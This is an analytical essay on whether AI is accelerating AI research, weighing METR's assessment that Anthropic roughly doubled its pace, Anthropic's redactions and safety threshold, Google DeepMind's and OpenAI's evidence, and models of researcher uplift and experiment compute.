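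Epoch AI sets the size of a point by fixing the scores of two reference models. That choice cancels out when we divide one period's growth rate by another's. A doubled rate means that models gain as many points in one year as they previously gained in two, not that they become twice as capable.

The shape of the curve causes more trouble because it magnifies small score differences near the top of a benchmark. If α is 0.1, a model 10 points above a benchmark's difficulty scores 73%, and models 30 and 40 points above it score 95% and 98%. Going from 95% to 98% therefore adds 10 points on the index, the same as going from 50% to 73%. Near the top, a few questions with wrong answer keys can move a model by several points.

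The formula also implies an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and other assumptions are possible. Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises from 50% to 73% in one year and from 73% to 95% in the next. Under the formula, progress was about twice as fast in the second year. If task difficulty followed a bell curve, it would be 1.7 times as fast, and if it followed a Laplace distribution, which has more extremely hard tasks, 2.7 times. Combining many benchmarks makes it easier to tell which assumption fits best, but may not be enough to decide between them.

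An index also covers only tasks that somebody can specify and grade, and even these are becoming harder to use. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models for METR and concluded, in the words of their title, that *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed measurement of this kind is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it mostly used to analyse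 the data.

The data included scores for models that Anthropic had not released. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR didn't ask to try these models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's records for their scores.

Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI.

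| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace | Months of earlier progress made in a year |
|---|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 | 23 |
| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 | 18 to 34 |
| AECI, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 | 13 to 35 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | 17 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 | 24 |

The confidence interval understates the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the error in each model's score and not the choice of which models to include. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing the assumption about how task difficulty varies, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. A value of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. The index by itself is therefore evidence of a faster pace, but it doesn't establish that the pace has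 doubled.

The lower figure for all developers is also hard to interpret. Bot Mutiny gives two explanations that METR considered. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too large and support a figure nearer 1.4. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, so comparing them with other companies' models could understate their progress, which would support a figure nearer 1.9.

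### A jump or a lasting change

A single unusually good model can also look like an acceleration. Anthropic found that its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6 had gained about 13.6 AECI points a year. Claude Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that trend, or roughly five months of progress at the old rate. Opus 4.7, which came out later but was less capable than Mythos Preview, was about one point above the trend. Mythos Preview might simply have been a larger model than its predecessors, and later models might return to the old rate of improvement.

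Six months of data could not have shown whether the pace had doubled or the best model's score had made a one-off jump. A doubled pace would have put the best model 6.8 points above the old line by then, which is hard to distinguish from a one-off jump of 5.8 points. After a year, a doubled pace would put it 13.6 points above the line, well beyond the 5.8 points expected from a one-off jump.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the public models alone are compatible with a jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace. He thinks newer, unreleased internal models rule out this explanation. METR was more cautious, concluding that the newer models made a lasting change more plausible than a one-off jump.

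METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This matters because a company can temporarily speed up progress with a larger training run. The other possible causes include AI assistance, hiring, better management and more compute for experiments. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, according to Bot Mutiny. METR could publish its main conclusions and say which ones depended on redacted evidence. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Anthropic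 co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

The published figures therefore support a weaker conclusion than METR's. From the AECI results alone, a reader could reasonably estimate 1.4 or 1.9, with wide uncertainty in both directions. METR's estimate of about 2 also relies on evidence that readers can't see, so they have to decide how much to trust METR.

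There are good reasons to trust METR's conclusions. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and it openly criticised the redactions. Mowshowitz says the team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. However, METR disclosed that its criticism could affect its future access to companies. One team member had also discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

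Anthropic also had some control over the scope of METR's evaluation. It dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion. The check doesn't bear directly on the pace of progress, but dropping it illustrates that an outside evaluator can measure only what the company agrees to show it.

Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled the question. According to METR, much of it had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about them. The doubling is therefore best treated as the judgement of well-informed people who looked at a lot of ambiguous evidence, which makes it stronger evidence than a staff survey but weaker than a measurement that other people can repeat.

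### Anthropic's threshold

The difference between 1.9 and 2 would hardly matter if Anthropic had not built a safety rule around a doubling. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the version that took effect in July 2026. It has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to its research.
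- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

Anthropic's public estimates moved towards this threshold during 2026. In April, when it released Mythos Preview, it estimated that the speedup was well below twofold. In its August risk report, which covered February to July, it reported a substantial speedup, but still less than twofold.

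Anthropic was less definite in a private version that METR read. Brinsa writes that the private version's central estimate was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in that version implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, because none of these methods can distinguish 1.97 from 2.03.

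Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low" in August, but ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company was much less confident in this rating than before, because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, though it thought they might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because faster progress can warn of later danger even if present models aren't dangerous.

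The estimates continued to rise in the autumn. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 in September reported a speedup of at least 1.5, according to Mowshowitz, and the card for one of the company's Haiku models reported about 1.7. He says the estimate rose from 1.7 to METR's 1.9 because newer internal models were added. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

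Cotra thinks it already has. She works at METR, but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. She argues that METR's best estimate of the pace is about 2 and that METR thinks AI is responsible for most of the increase, while the rule requires only that this be plausible.

However, METR compared the current pace with an average over 19 months, while Anthropic's rule refers to the *fastest* sustained pace before AI contributed much. Suppose Anthropic's models had gained 8 points a year for the first six of those months and 14 points a year for the remaining 13. The average would be about 12 points a year, and a current pace of 23 would be 1.9 times that average but only 1.6 times the faster pace. Brinsa notes that Anthropic did have a relatively slow period before late 2025, so the choice of baseline could make a real difference.

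The August statement used yet another baseline. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) describes it as how fast the work would go without AI assistance. By that standard, AI could be doubling a company's pace even if the company were no faster than last year, because its pace might have halved without AI.

Anthropic is evidently close to meeting its first condition, but it is unclear whether it has, because the uncertainty in the index is much larger than the remaining gap. Clearer data could take many months. A safety rule of this kind needs to specify in advance what the company will do when the index's plausible range includes the threshold.

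### Google DeepMind's steady index

In October 2026, the month of its safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speedup in its own AI progress, according to the news site Decrypt, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind credited this to more compute and organisational investment. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to the work.

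In an interview published on November 29, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that help build their successors, a major factor in the company's recent progress. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he also credited it for the faster launch schedule. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, points out that he did not claim the process runs without people.

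The launch schedule is weak evidence of faster progress. Google released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, but Faisal describes them as having different trade-offs between speed and depth. A company can release several versions of one generation in quick succession without reaching the next generation any sooner.

Kavukcuoglu's claim could also be consistent with the October finding. Even steady progress requires growing research effort. AI could have been a major factor in 2026 by supplying much of the extra effort, while the index kept rising at its old rate. Or the pace may have changed between October and late November, but six weeks is too short to tell.

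### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI has published the pretraining loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same data from its own codebase. Lower loss is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year, or 7.1 times as fast, after the trend changed in February 2026.

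This does not mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast. Pretraining loss leaves out the later stages of training, which produced much of the progress since 2024. If companies paid less attention to pretraining in those years, the old rate was unusually low, which would exaggerate the speedup. The test data also all come from one codebase, so better programming data in training could lower this loss much more than it improved the model in other areas.

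Loss does not generally exaggerate progress. In the usual formulas, each equal fall in loss requires a larger multiple of compute than the last, so a sevenfold faster fall would imply an even greater acceleration in effective compute. Nothing else in OpenAI's published evidence suggests an acceleration that large, so the particular dataset or the slow earlier years probably explain much of the faster fall. Still, something in OpenAI's pretraining clearly improved in 2026, perhaps through better methods, much larger training runs, or both.

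OpenAI also has its own version of the ECI, which is more naturally compared with Anthropic's figures because it measures finished models. In September, OpenAI wrote that the overall pace of progress would probably not increase as much as its measures of researchers' activity. It still thought the evidence fitted its staff's impression that agents were meaningfully accelerating research.

### The public trend

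Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looked for acceleration across the whole field. It took four measures of capability, including the ECI, and fitted several curves to each, such as a straight line and one that gets steeper over time. It then tested how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit. This is a sensible test because a more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better but doesn't necessarily predict better.

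Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. OpenAI released the first widely known reasoning model in September 2024, more than a year before the change that METR found at Anthropic. A jump in the trend at that time is weak evidence about the effect of coding agents, but it illustrates how a single new method can speed up progress for a while, whether people or AI wrote the code.

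Since then the public trend has looked fairly straight. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best ECI score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174 in November, five points above the previous record and ahead of the trend. Five points is about four months of progress at that rate, so it will take several more models to tell whether the public trend has become steeper too.

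### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement is probably real. Companies use AI in different ways, and one may have made a discovery that the others lack. One company can also speed up without the frontier as a whole doing so. Suppose the best public score rises by 14 points in a year, while one company's models go from five points behind the best to five points ahead. That company's models have gained 24 points, 1.7 times the frontier's gain. The company couldn't keep gaining at that rate unless the frontier also sped up, because once it was ahead, its own models would set the frontier.

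Unreleased models could account for another part. METR dated Anthropic's unreleased models by when most employees could use them, while outsiders usually have to go by the release date. If the delay between internal use and release grows from two months to five over a year, the public sees only nine months' worth of the company's progress that year. A doubled pace of progress inside the company would then look like a 1.5-fold speedup from outside. A growing delay could explain why Anthropic's internal figures rose faster than the public trend, but it would not by itself explain Google DeepMind's result, which came from the company's own index.

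The choice of benchmarks affects these measurements. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have their own index, and they may give different weight to coding, mathematics or general knowledge. If AI had recently improved much faster at coding than at anything else, an index with many coding tests would show an acceleration that a broader one would not. The companies also choose when to retire a benchmark on which their models score nearly 100%. If they keep it, measured recent progress depends on the few questions the models still get wrong, while replacing it makes the result depend on how well scores on the new benchmark can be placed on the old scale.

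Start dates matter at least as much. METR's comparison period includes Anthropic's slow stretch, and OpenAI's fit compares nine months with more than three years. In both cases, a slow earlier period makes the recent change look larger. An analyst who chooses the break after looking at the data will also tend to find a steeper line on one side, even when the pace never changed and the scores were just noisy.

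The evidence makes it likely that Anthropic's pace increased, probably by a factor of 1.4 to 2. The case for a similar increase at OpenAI is weaker, and Google DeepMind's own index is evidence against one there, at least up to October. Greenblatt, who had access to much of the same public evidence, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz, so even the low end of the estimate for Anthropic is higher than he expected.

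The companies could reduce much of this uncertainty without revealing how they train their models. They could let an outside evaluator run the same benchmarks on all their old and new models, including unreleased ones. The evaluator would also need to know when staff began using each model. Results from even a handful of models per company would show whether Anthropic's index and Google DeepMind's differ because of the models or because of the tests.

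## How much of the acceleration is due to AI

If Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, AI assistance is only one possible reason. The company has also bought far more chips, and the comparison period included a slow stretch. METR tentatively attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, perhaps 80%. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI Anthropic would be improving its models only about 1.2 times as fast as before.

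### What the 80% rests on

METR describes this figure as substantially uncertain, and Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw forecasts for a future model and analyses of how much AI speeds people up, in addition to the data it used to measure the pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also lists employee surveys among the evidence METR saw. But METR published no separate estimates of AI's contribution to each stage of training.

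According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers had seen "signs of life". So if AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, it must do so mostly by making people faster.

METR thinks other factors contributed more than AI did in late 2025, when the acceleration began. The public evidence doesn't identify them, but Anthropic's code output suggests that AI was not yet helping enough to double the pace. In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic's staff merged 2.5 times as much code per person as before. Under Kwa's formula, that implies a researcher uplift of about 1.6, which Greenblatt's constants convert to an overall speedup of 1.19. The same calculation gives 1.51 for the second quarter of 2026. If the pace was 1.9 times the old one in late 2025, AI assistance explained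 about a fifth of the increase then and a little over half by mid-2026.

These estimates have the same weaknesses as the code count, and they end several months before METR's assessment. The index also gives only one average pace for the whole period since October 2025, so Anthropic may have sped up gradually, with AI responsible for a growing share of progress each month.

### Faster researchers need more chips

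METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause, but growth in experiment compute could still be one. Tadepalli argued on November 28 that experiment compute explains much of the acceleration, because a company whose researchers get faster has a strong reason to buy more of it.

His argument uses Greenblatt's formula, in which researcher uplift has an exponent of 0.55 and experiment compute 0.45. An extra chip is worth more when researchers have more experiments ready to run on it. In the formula, the value of one more unit of compute is proportional to

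(researcher uplift / experiment compute)^0.55

A sensible company buys compute until the last unit is worth just what it costs. Suppose AI multiplies researcher uplift by K and the price of compute stays the same. The company will then multiply its experiment compute by K as well, since that brings the ratio back to its old value. Algorithmic progress becomes

K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, 55% of that speedup comes from faster researchers and 45% from extra compute. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, reports that he applies this split to METR's 80%. Faster researchers then account for 44% of the acceleration, extra experiment compute for 36%, and other causes for the remaining 20%.

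If he is right, researchers may have sped up much less than the doubling seems to imply. If METR's 80% means an overall speedup of 1.8, and algorithms produce two thirds of progress, as Greenblatt assumes, then algorithmic progress must be 2.2 times as fast. That would require an uplift of 4.2 if experiment compute had stayed on its previous trend, but only 2.2 if compute rose in step with uplift. The lower figure is well within the range of 1.5 to 2.5 inferred from the code counts.

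Barlark quotes one Anthropic staff member who said that people could now "spam 10 ideas" and see which worked, and another who said they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". Trying ten ideas instead of one takes more compute unless each experiment is smaller.

The exact split is less certain than the general point, partly because it depends on the labour exponent. Faster researchers would account for 56% of the acceleration with an exponent of 0.7, but 34% with an exponent of 0.42, which is roughly what company budgets imply.

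AI's share also depends on what extra compute costs, as Tadepalli acknowledges. A company can get more compute for experiments by buying chips or by diverting them from training and paying customers, and either may become more expensive the more the company does it. If the cost of the last unit rises with each doubling of compute, the company adds less compute and AI deserves more of the credit. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the combined gain reaches 80% only if this cost rises about two and a half times with each doubling. But in the same formula, a rise of about 15% per doubling brings AI's share of the whole acceleration up to half. It is therefore safer to conclude that AI's share is well below 80% than to conclude, as his headline does, that it is below half.

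Another possibility is that Anthropic couldn't reallocate its compute quickly enough. For AI to account for 80% of the combined gain, the company would have to have made less than a third of the best adjustment. Tadepalli finds this hard to believe, since he expects AI companies to think constantly about how to divide their compute.

None of this shows that Anthropic's experiment compute rose faster than before. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You for Epoch AI, reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But that spending includes the cost of serving customers. Earlier progress also relied on growing compute, so only growth above the earlier rate can explain an acceleration. Anthropic has begun to publish how it allocates its compute. Quarterly figures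 for research compute since 2024 would test Tadepalli's argument much better than any formula.

### Whether AI gets the credit

If the extra compute was real, METR may have credited it to AI because it only became useful once AI had made researchers faster. This is Tadepalli's charitable reading, as reported by Barlark. Counting this way is reasonable, but it answers only one of the questions people might have.

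An estimate of how Anthropic would be doing without AI should count the extra compute as AI's contribution, since the company would not have bought it for slower researchers. Without AI, the whole 80% would disappear. A forecast of what a better model will do should also count the extra compute, provided the company can keep buying chips.

Estimating the effect of a government cap on experiment compute requires counting compute's contribution separately. In the example above, with an uplift of 2.2, holding compute to its old path would reduce the overall speedup from 1.8 to about 1.36, which removes more than half of the acceleration. Taking away the AI would remove all of it. The two effects overlap because each input makes the other more valuable. This is why Tadepalli thinks his result favours rules that restrict research compute, such as the caps the AI Futures Project has proposed.

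Some of the extra compute may have had little to do with faster researchers. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold at OpenAI, and points out that more revenue means more money for compute. If Anthropic bought chips because customers were paying for Claude, it would have had more compute for experiments even if its own researchers had never used the model, so it would be a mistake to credit that compute to AI assistance.

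The distinction matters for Anthropic's safety threshold, which requires that the acceleration plausibly come from AI automating research *rather than* from faster growth in compute or other inputs. Compute that the company buys because AI has made its researchers faster seems to fit both descriptions. Anthropic should specify whether the threshold counts this compute as AI's contribution. If it does, AI comes close to doubling the pace, but if not, Tadepalli's split gives AI a speedup of only about 1.4.

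### Working backwards from a doubling

Cotra starts from the same assessment and asks how much faster researchers must have become. For AI to have doubled the pace of overall progress while training compute grew as before, algorithmic progress must be 2.5 times as fast if algorithms produce two thirds of progress, or 3 times as fast if they produce half. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speedup and AI's share of it.

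She then assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, which gives each an exponent of 0.5. If compute stays on its old path, the labour uplift must be the square of the algorithmic progress multiplier, or 4 to 9. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same by hiring any number of people.

Squaring magnifies any error in the measured pace. The next table applies her method to several estimates of Anthropic's pace, assuming that algorithms produce two thirds of progress and that AI caused the entire speedup.

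| Overall pace, compared with before | Algorithmic progress multiplier | Uplift needed, compute on its old path | Uplift needed, compute rising in step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (all developers included) | 1.6 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 1.9 (main analysis) | 2.35 | 5.5 | 2.35 |
| 2 (METR's judgment) | 2.5 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| 2.8 (top of the confidence interval) | 3.7 | 13.7 | 3.7 |

The published evidence is compatible with an uplift from below 2 to well above 10. The estimate depends about as much on whether experiment compute rose as on whether the pace is 1.4 or 2.

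Cotra also accounts for faster progress using up the easier ideas sooner. Anthropic's human workforce has presumably kept growing at about its old rate, so AI has to supply more and more labour to sustain the faster pace. She guesses that this brings the required uplift to about 10 today, but stresses that it could be much higher or lower.

A rough calculation gives a similar number. If algorithms used to become three times as efficient every year, and progress has now been 2.5 times as fast for six months, algorithms are about 2.3 times as efficient as they would have been without the speedup. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With the AI Futures Model's value of 0.315, finding the next idea takes about 1.3 times as much research, and the required uplift rises from 6.3 to 10.5. With a β of 1, which fits Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration, in which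 effort and efficiency both triple, the required uplift rises to about 32. That is very hard to believe for an AI that can't yet do the most important research on its own. So either ideas are not getting harder to find that quickly, or something besides AI labour also contributed to the doubling.

### The twelvefold self-reports

Cotra finds her figure of 10 surprisingly close to informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who say that internal models now give them an uplift of about 12. This agreement is weaker support than it sounds, because an inference that could have produced 3, 10 or 30 would have agreed with many possible survey results.

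The staff may also have been estimating speed instead of value. If they meant that their current tasks would take 12 times as long without AI, the ratio between speed and value in METR's survey would imply a gain in value of about 2.1 to 4.8 times. In April, staff reported an uplift of 4 times, while Greenblatt guessed 1.55.

The two numbers may not be independent either. Cotra's inference starts from METR's judgment that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, and METR looked at employee surveys, among much else, before making that judgment. If staff impressions influenced METR's judgment, their agreement with Cotra's result is partly circular. We can't tell how much influence they had.

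A controlled experiment could avoid these problems. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (Bravansky and Mahamud, 2026) asked all participants to make the same script for fine-tuning a model run faster. It randomly assigned them to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave each person eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speedup of 1.8x.

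Everyone in the pilot had the same task, so nobody could inflate the result by doing extra work that AI had made easy. But the pilot compares two models rather than AI with no AI, so estimating the total uplift requires another number. In February, the median estimate among Anthropic's staff was that Opus 4.6 gave a 2x gain. If that was right, the gain with Fable 5 on a similar task would be about 3.6x. A 12x gain would require the company's internal models to be more than three times as useful as Fable 5.

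They may be much better, but this task probably favours AI already, because it has a clear numerical goal and participants can quickly find out whether a change helped. Choosing which model design to test at full size has neither advantage. Optimisation also tends to slow as the easy savings run out, so a modest difference in the final result can correspond to several hours of work. The method is more promising than the number and would be worth repeating on several kinds of research task, with some participants working without AI.

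### Why the required uplift varies

Forecasters and companies have given very different figures for the uplift that would double progress, partly because they don't all mean the same doubling. The last column converts each figure to a common target, a doubling of overall progress at a given moment, assuming experiment compute stays on its previous path.

| Source | Uplift for a doubling | What doubles | Uplift for the common target |
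|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa, July 2026 | About 3.5 | Algorithmic progress only | 5.3 |
| Greenblatt, April 2026 | 5.3 | Overall progress | 5.3 |
| AI Futures Model, as Greenblatt understands it | About 8 | Overall progress | About 8 |
| Cotra, November 2026 | About 10 | Overall progress, after several months at the faster pace | 6.3 to 9 |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Ten times what it observed, so about 40 | Overall progress | About 40, or 15 if its staff overestimated |

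Kwa uses Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 but leaves out the contribution of training compute. With that exponent, an uplift of 3.5 doubles the speed of algorithmic progress, but overall progress becomes only 1.67 times as fast if a third of it comes from training compute. The omission matters because Kwa was trying to predict when Anthropic would reach its threshold, and under Greenblatt's split between algorithms and compute, the company would need an uplift 1.5 times as large.

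Greenblatt and the AI Futures Model differ because they make different assumptions about how much labour can achieve with the same chips. An uplift of 8 doubles overall progress in Greenblatt's formula if the labour exponent is 0.44 instead of 0.55. The AI Futures Model gives experiment compute more weight and limits how far labour can replace it, which has about the same effect as lowering the exponent.

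Cotra's exponent of 0.5 lies between these two, and so does the lower end of her range for the common target. The upper end, 9, comes from assuming that algorithms account for only half of progress. Her estimate differs from the others mainly because she also accounts for the easier ideas that researchers have already used up. The other forecasts describe the moment when progress first doubles, and they would need a similar correction to describe what it takes to keep progress at that rate.

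Anthropic's figure is the outlier. An uplift of 40 fits Greenblatt's formula only if the labour exponent is about 0.25, just below the range he finds plausible. But if the true uplift in April was closer to his guess of 1.55 than to the survey's 4, ten times that is only about 15, and the exponent would be 0.34. Anthropic has not published its method, so it is unclear whether it thought compute was very important or didn't take its own survey literally. Six months later, METR estimated that the pace was about double, though the staff's reported uplift had only tripled. That suggests the April estimate was too cautious, unless much of the doubling came from something other than uplift.

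All of these figures assume that experiment compute stays on its previous path. If a company increases its compute in step with uplift, an uplift of only 2.5 would double overall progress under Greenblatt's split.

### Whether it compounds

Cotra worries that the pace will keep rising beyond double, because better models will keep making researchers faster. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, earlier than most outside researchers' projections, including *AI 2027*.

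For progress to keep accelerating, uplift has to grow faster than ideas get harder to find. Under the assumptions used above for Cotra's figure of 10, keeping algorithmic progress at 2.5 times its old pace for another year would require uplift to multiply over that year by roughly 2.8 if β is 0.315, or by about 27 if β is 1.

The uplift that Kwa's formula infers from Anthropic's code rose from 1.6 to 2.8 in two quarters, a rate that would slightly more than triple it in a year. Anthropic staff's own estimates rose from 2 in February to about 12 in the autumn, a rate of nearly fifteenfold a year, but the surveys are too different to compare. On either measure, the acceleration would continue with the lower β and fade with the higher one. The forecast of superintelligence within a year therefore depends heavily on β, which nobody has measured well, and on uplift continuing to rise as fast as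 it did in an exceptional year.

Others reach fast forecasts by extending different trends. Benjamin Todd, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI leads. He projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. But the tasks that people hand over first are probably the ones AI does best, so we can't use the rise from 1% to 26% of the work in six months to predict how long the last quarter will take.

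METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the coming year. This is important evidence because METR saw internal forecasts, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks. According to Barlark, METR saw no significant bottleneck from experiment compute in the next twelve months. Tadepalli thinks this is because Anthropic can keep adding compute. That would explain how a staff member could feel held back by compute when METR saw no bottleneck. Researchers may always want more chips than they have, but progress can still accelerate as long as the supply keeps growing.

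In *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, O'Shei (2026) doubts that AI can accelerate research for long and argues that faster labour only shifts the bottleneck to hardware, electricity, clean data and the checking of results.

This objection doesn't undermine Cotra's estimate of current uplift, because she already assumes that compute matters as much as labour, which is why she needs such a large uplift to explain a doubling. It is a better objection to extending the trend. If labour and compute are even mild complements, each further increase in uplift helps less than the last, and a simple extrapolation doesn't account for this. Methods that help only in large training runs also make it harder for software alone to sustain an acceleration, though Davidson expects the effect to be small.

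For now, compute is still growing quickly. Kwa wrote in July that it was tripling every year, which by itself increases effective research input about 1.6-fold a year. If compute grew eightfold over two years while uplift reached 3.5, research input would be 5.1 times as high. Part of that increase would be needed to maintain the old pace as ideas get harder to find, but compute growth could keep progress fast even if the feedback from AI turned out to be weak.

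Chip budgets probably can't keep growing this fast for many years. At You's rate of fourfold annual growth, Anthropic's yearly compute spending would rise from almost $40 billion to about $160 billion in one year and $640 billion in two. METR's one-year forecast and O'Shei's objection could both be right, because a limit that takes effect in 2028 would not prevent a large acceleration in 2027.

Checking results could become a problem sooner. Since AI can't yet make the most important contributions on its own, people still have to decide which results to believe and what to put into the next large run. If uplift continues to rise, Amdahl's law implies that those decisions will take up a growing share of the work until AI can make them reliably too. The "signs of life" that researchers described to METR concern AI making important contributions on its own, so a follow-up assessment could usefully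 report whether they have led to results that changed a frontier model.

Even a steeply rising index might not mean that superintelligence is close. METR is unsure how performance on well-specified tasks relates to broader abilities. The index will also become less reliable as scores approach 100%, just when people need it to tell whether the pace of progress has doubled and levelled off or is still rising.
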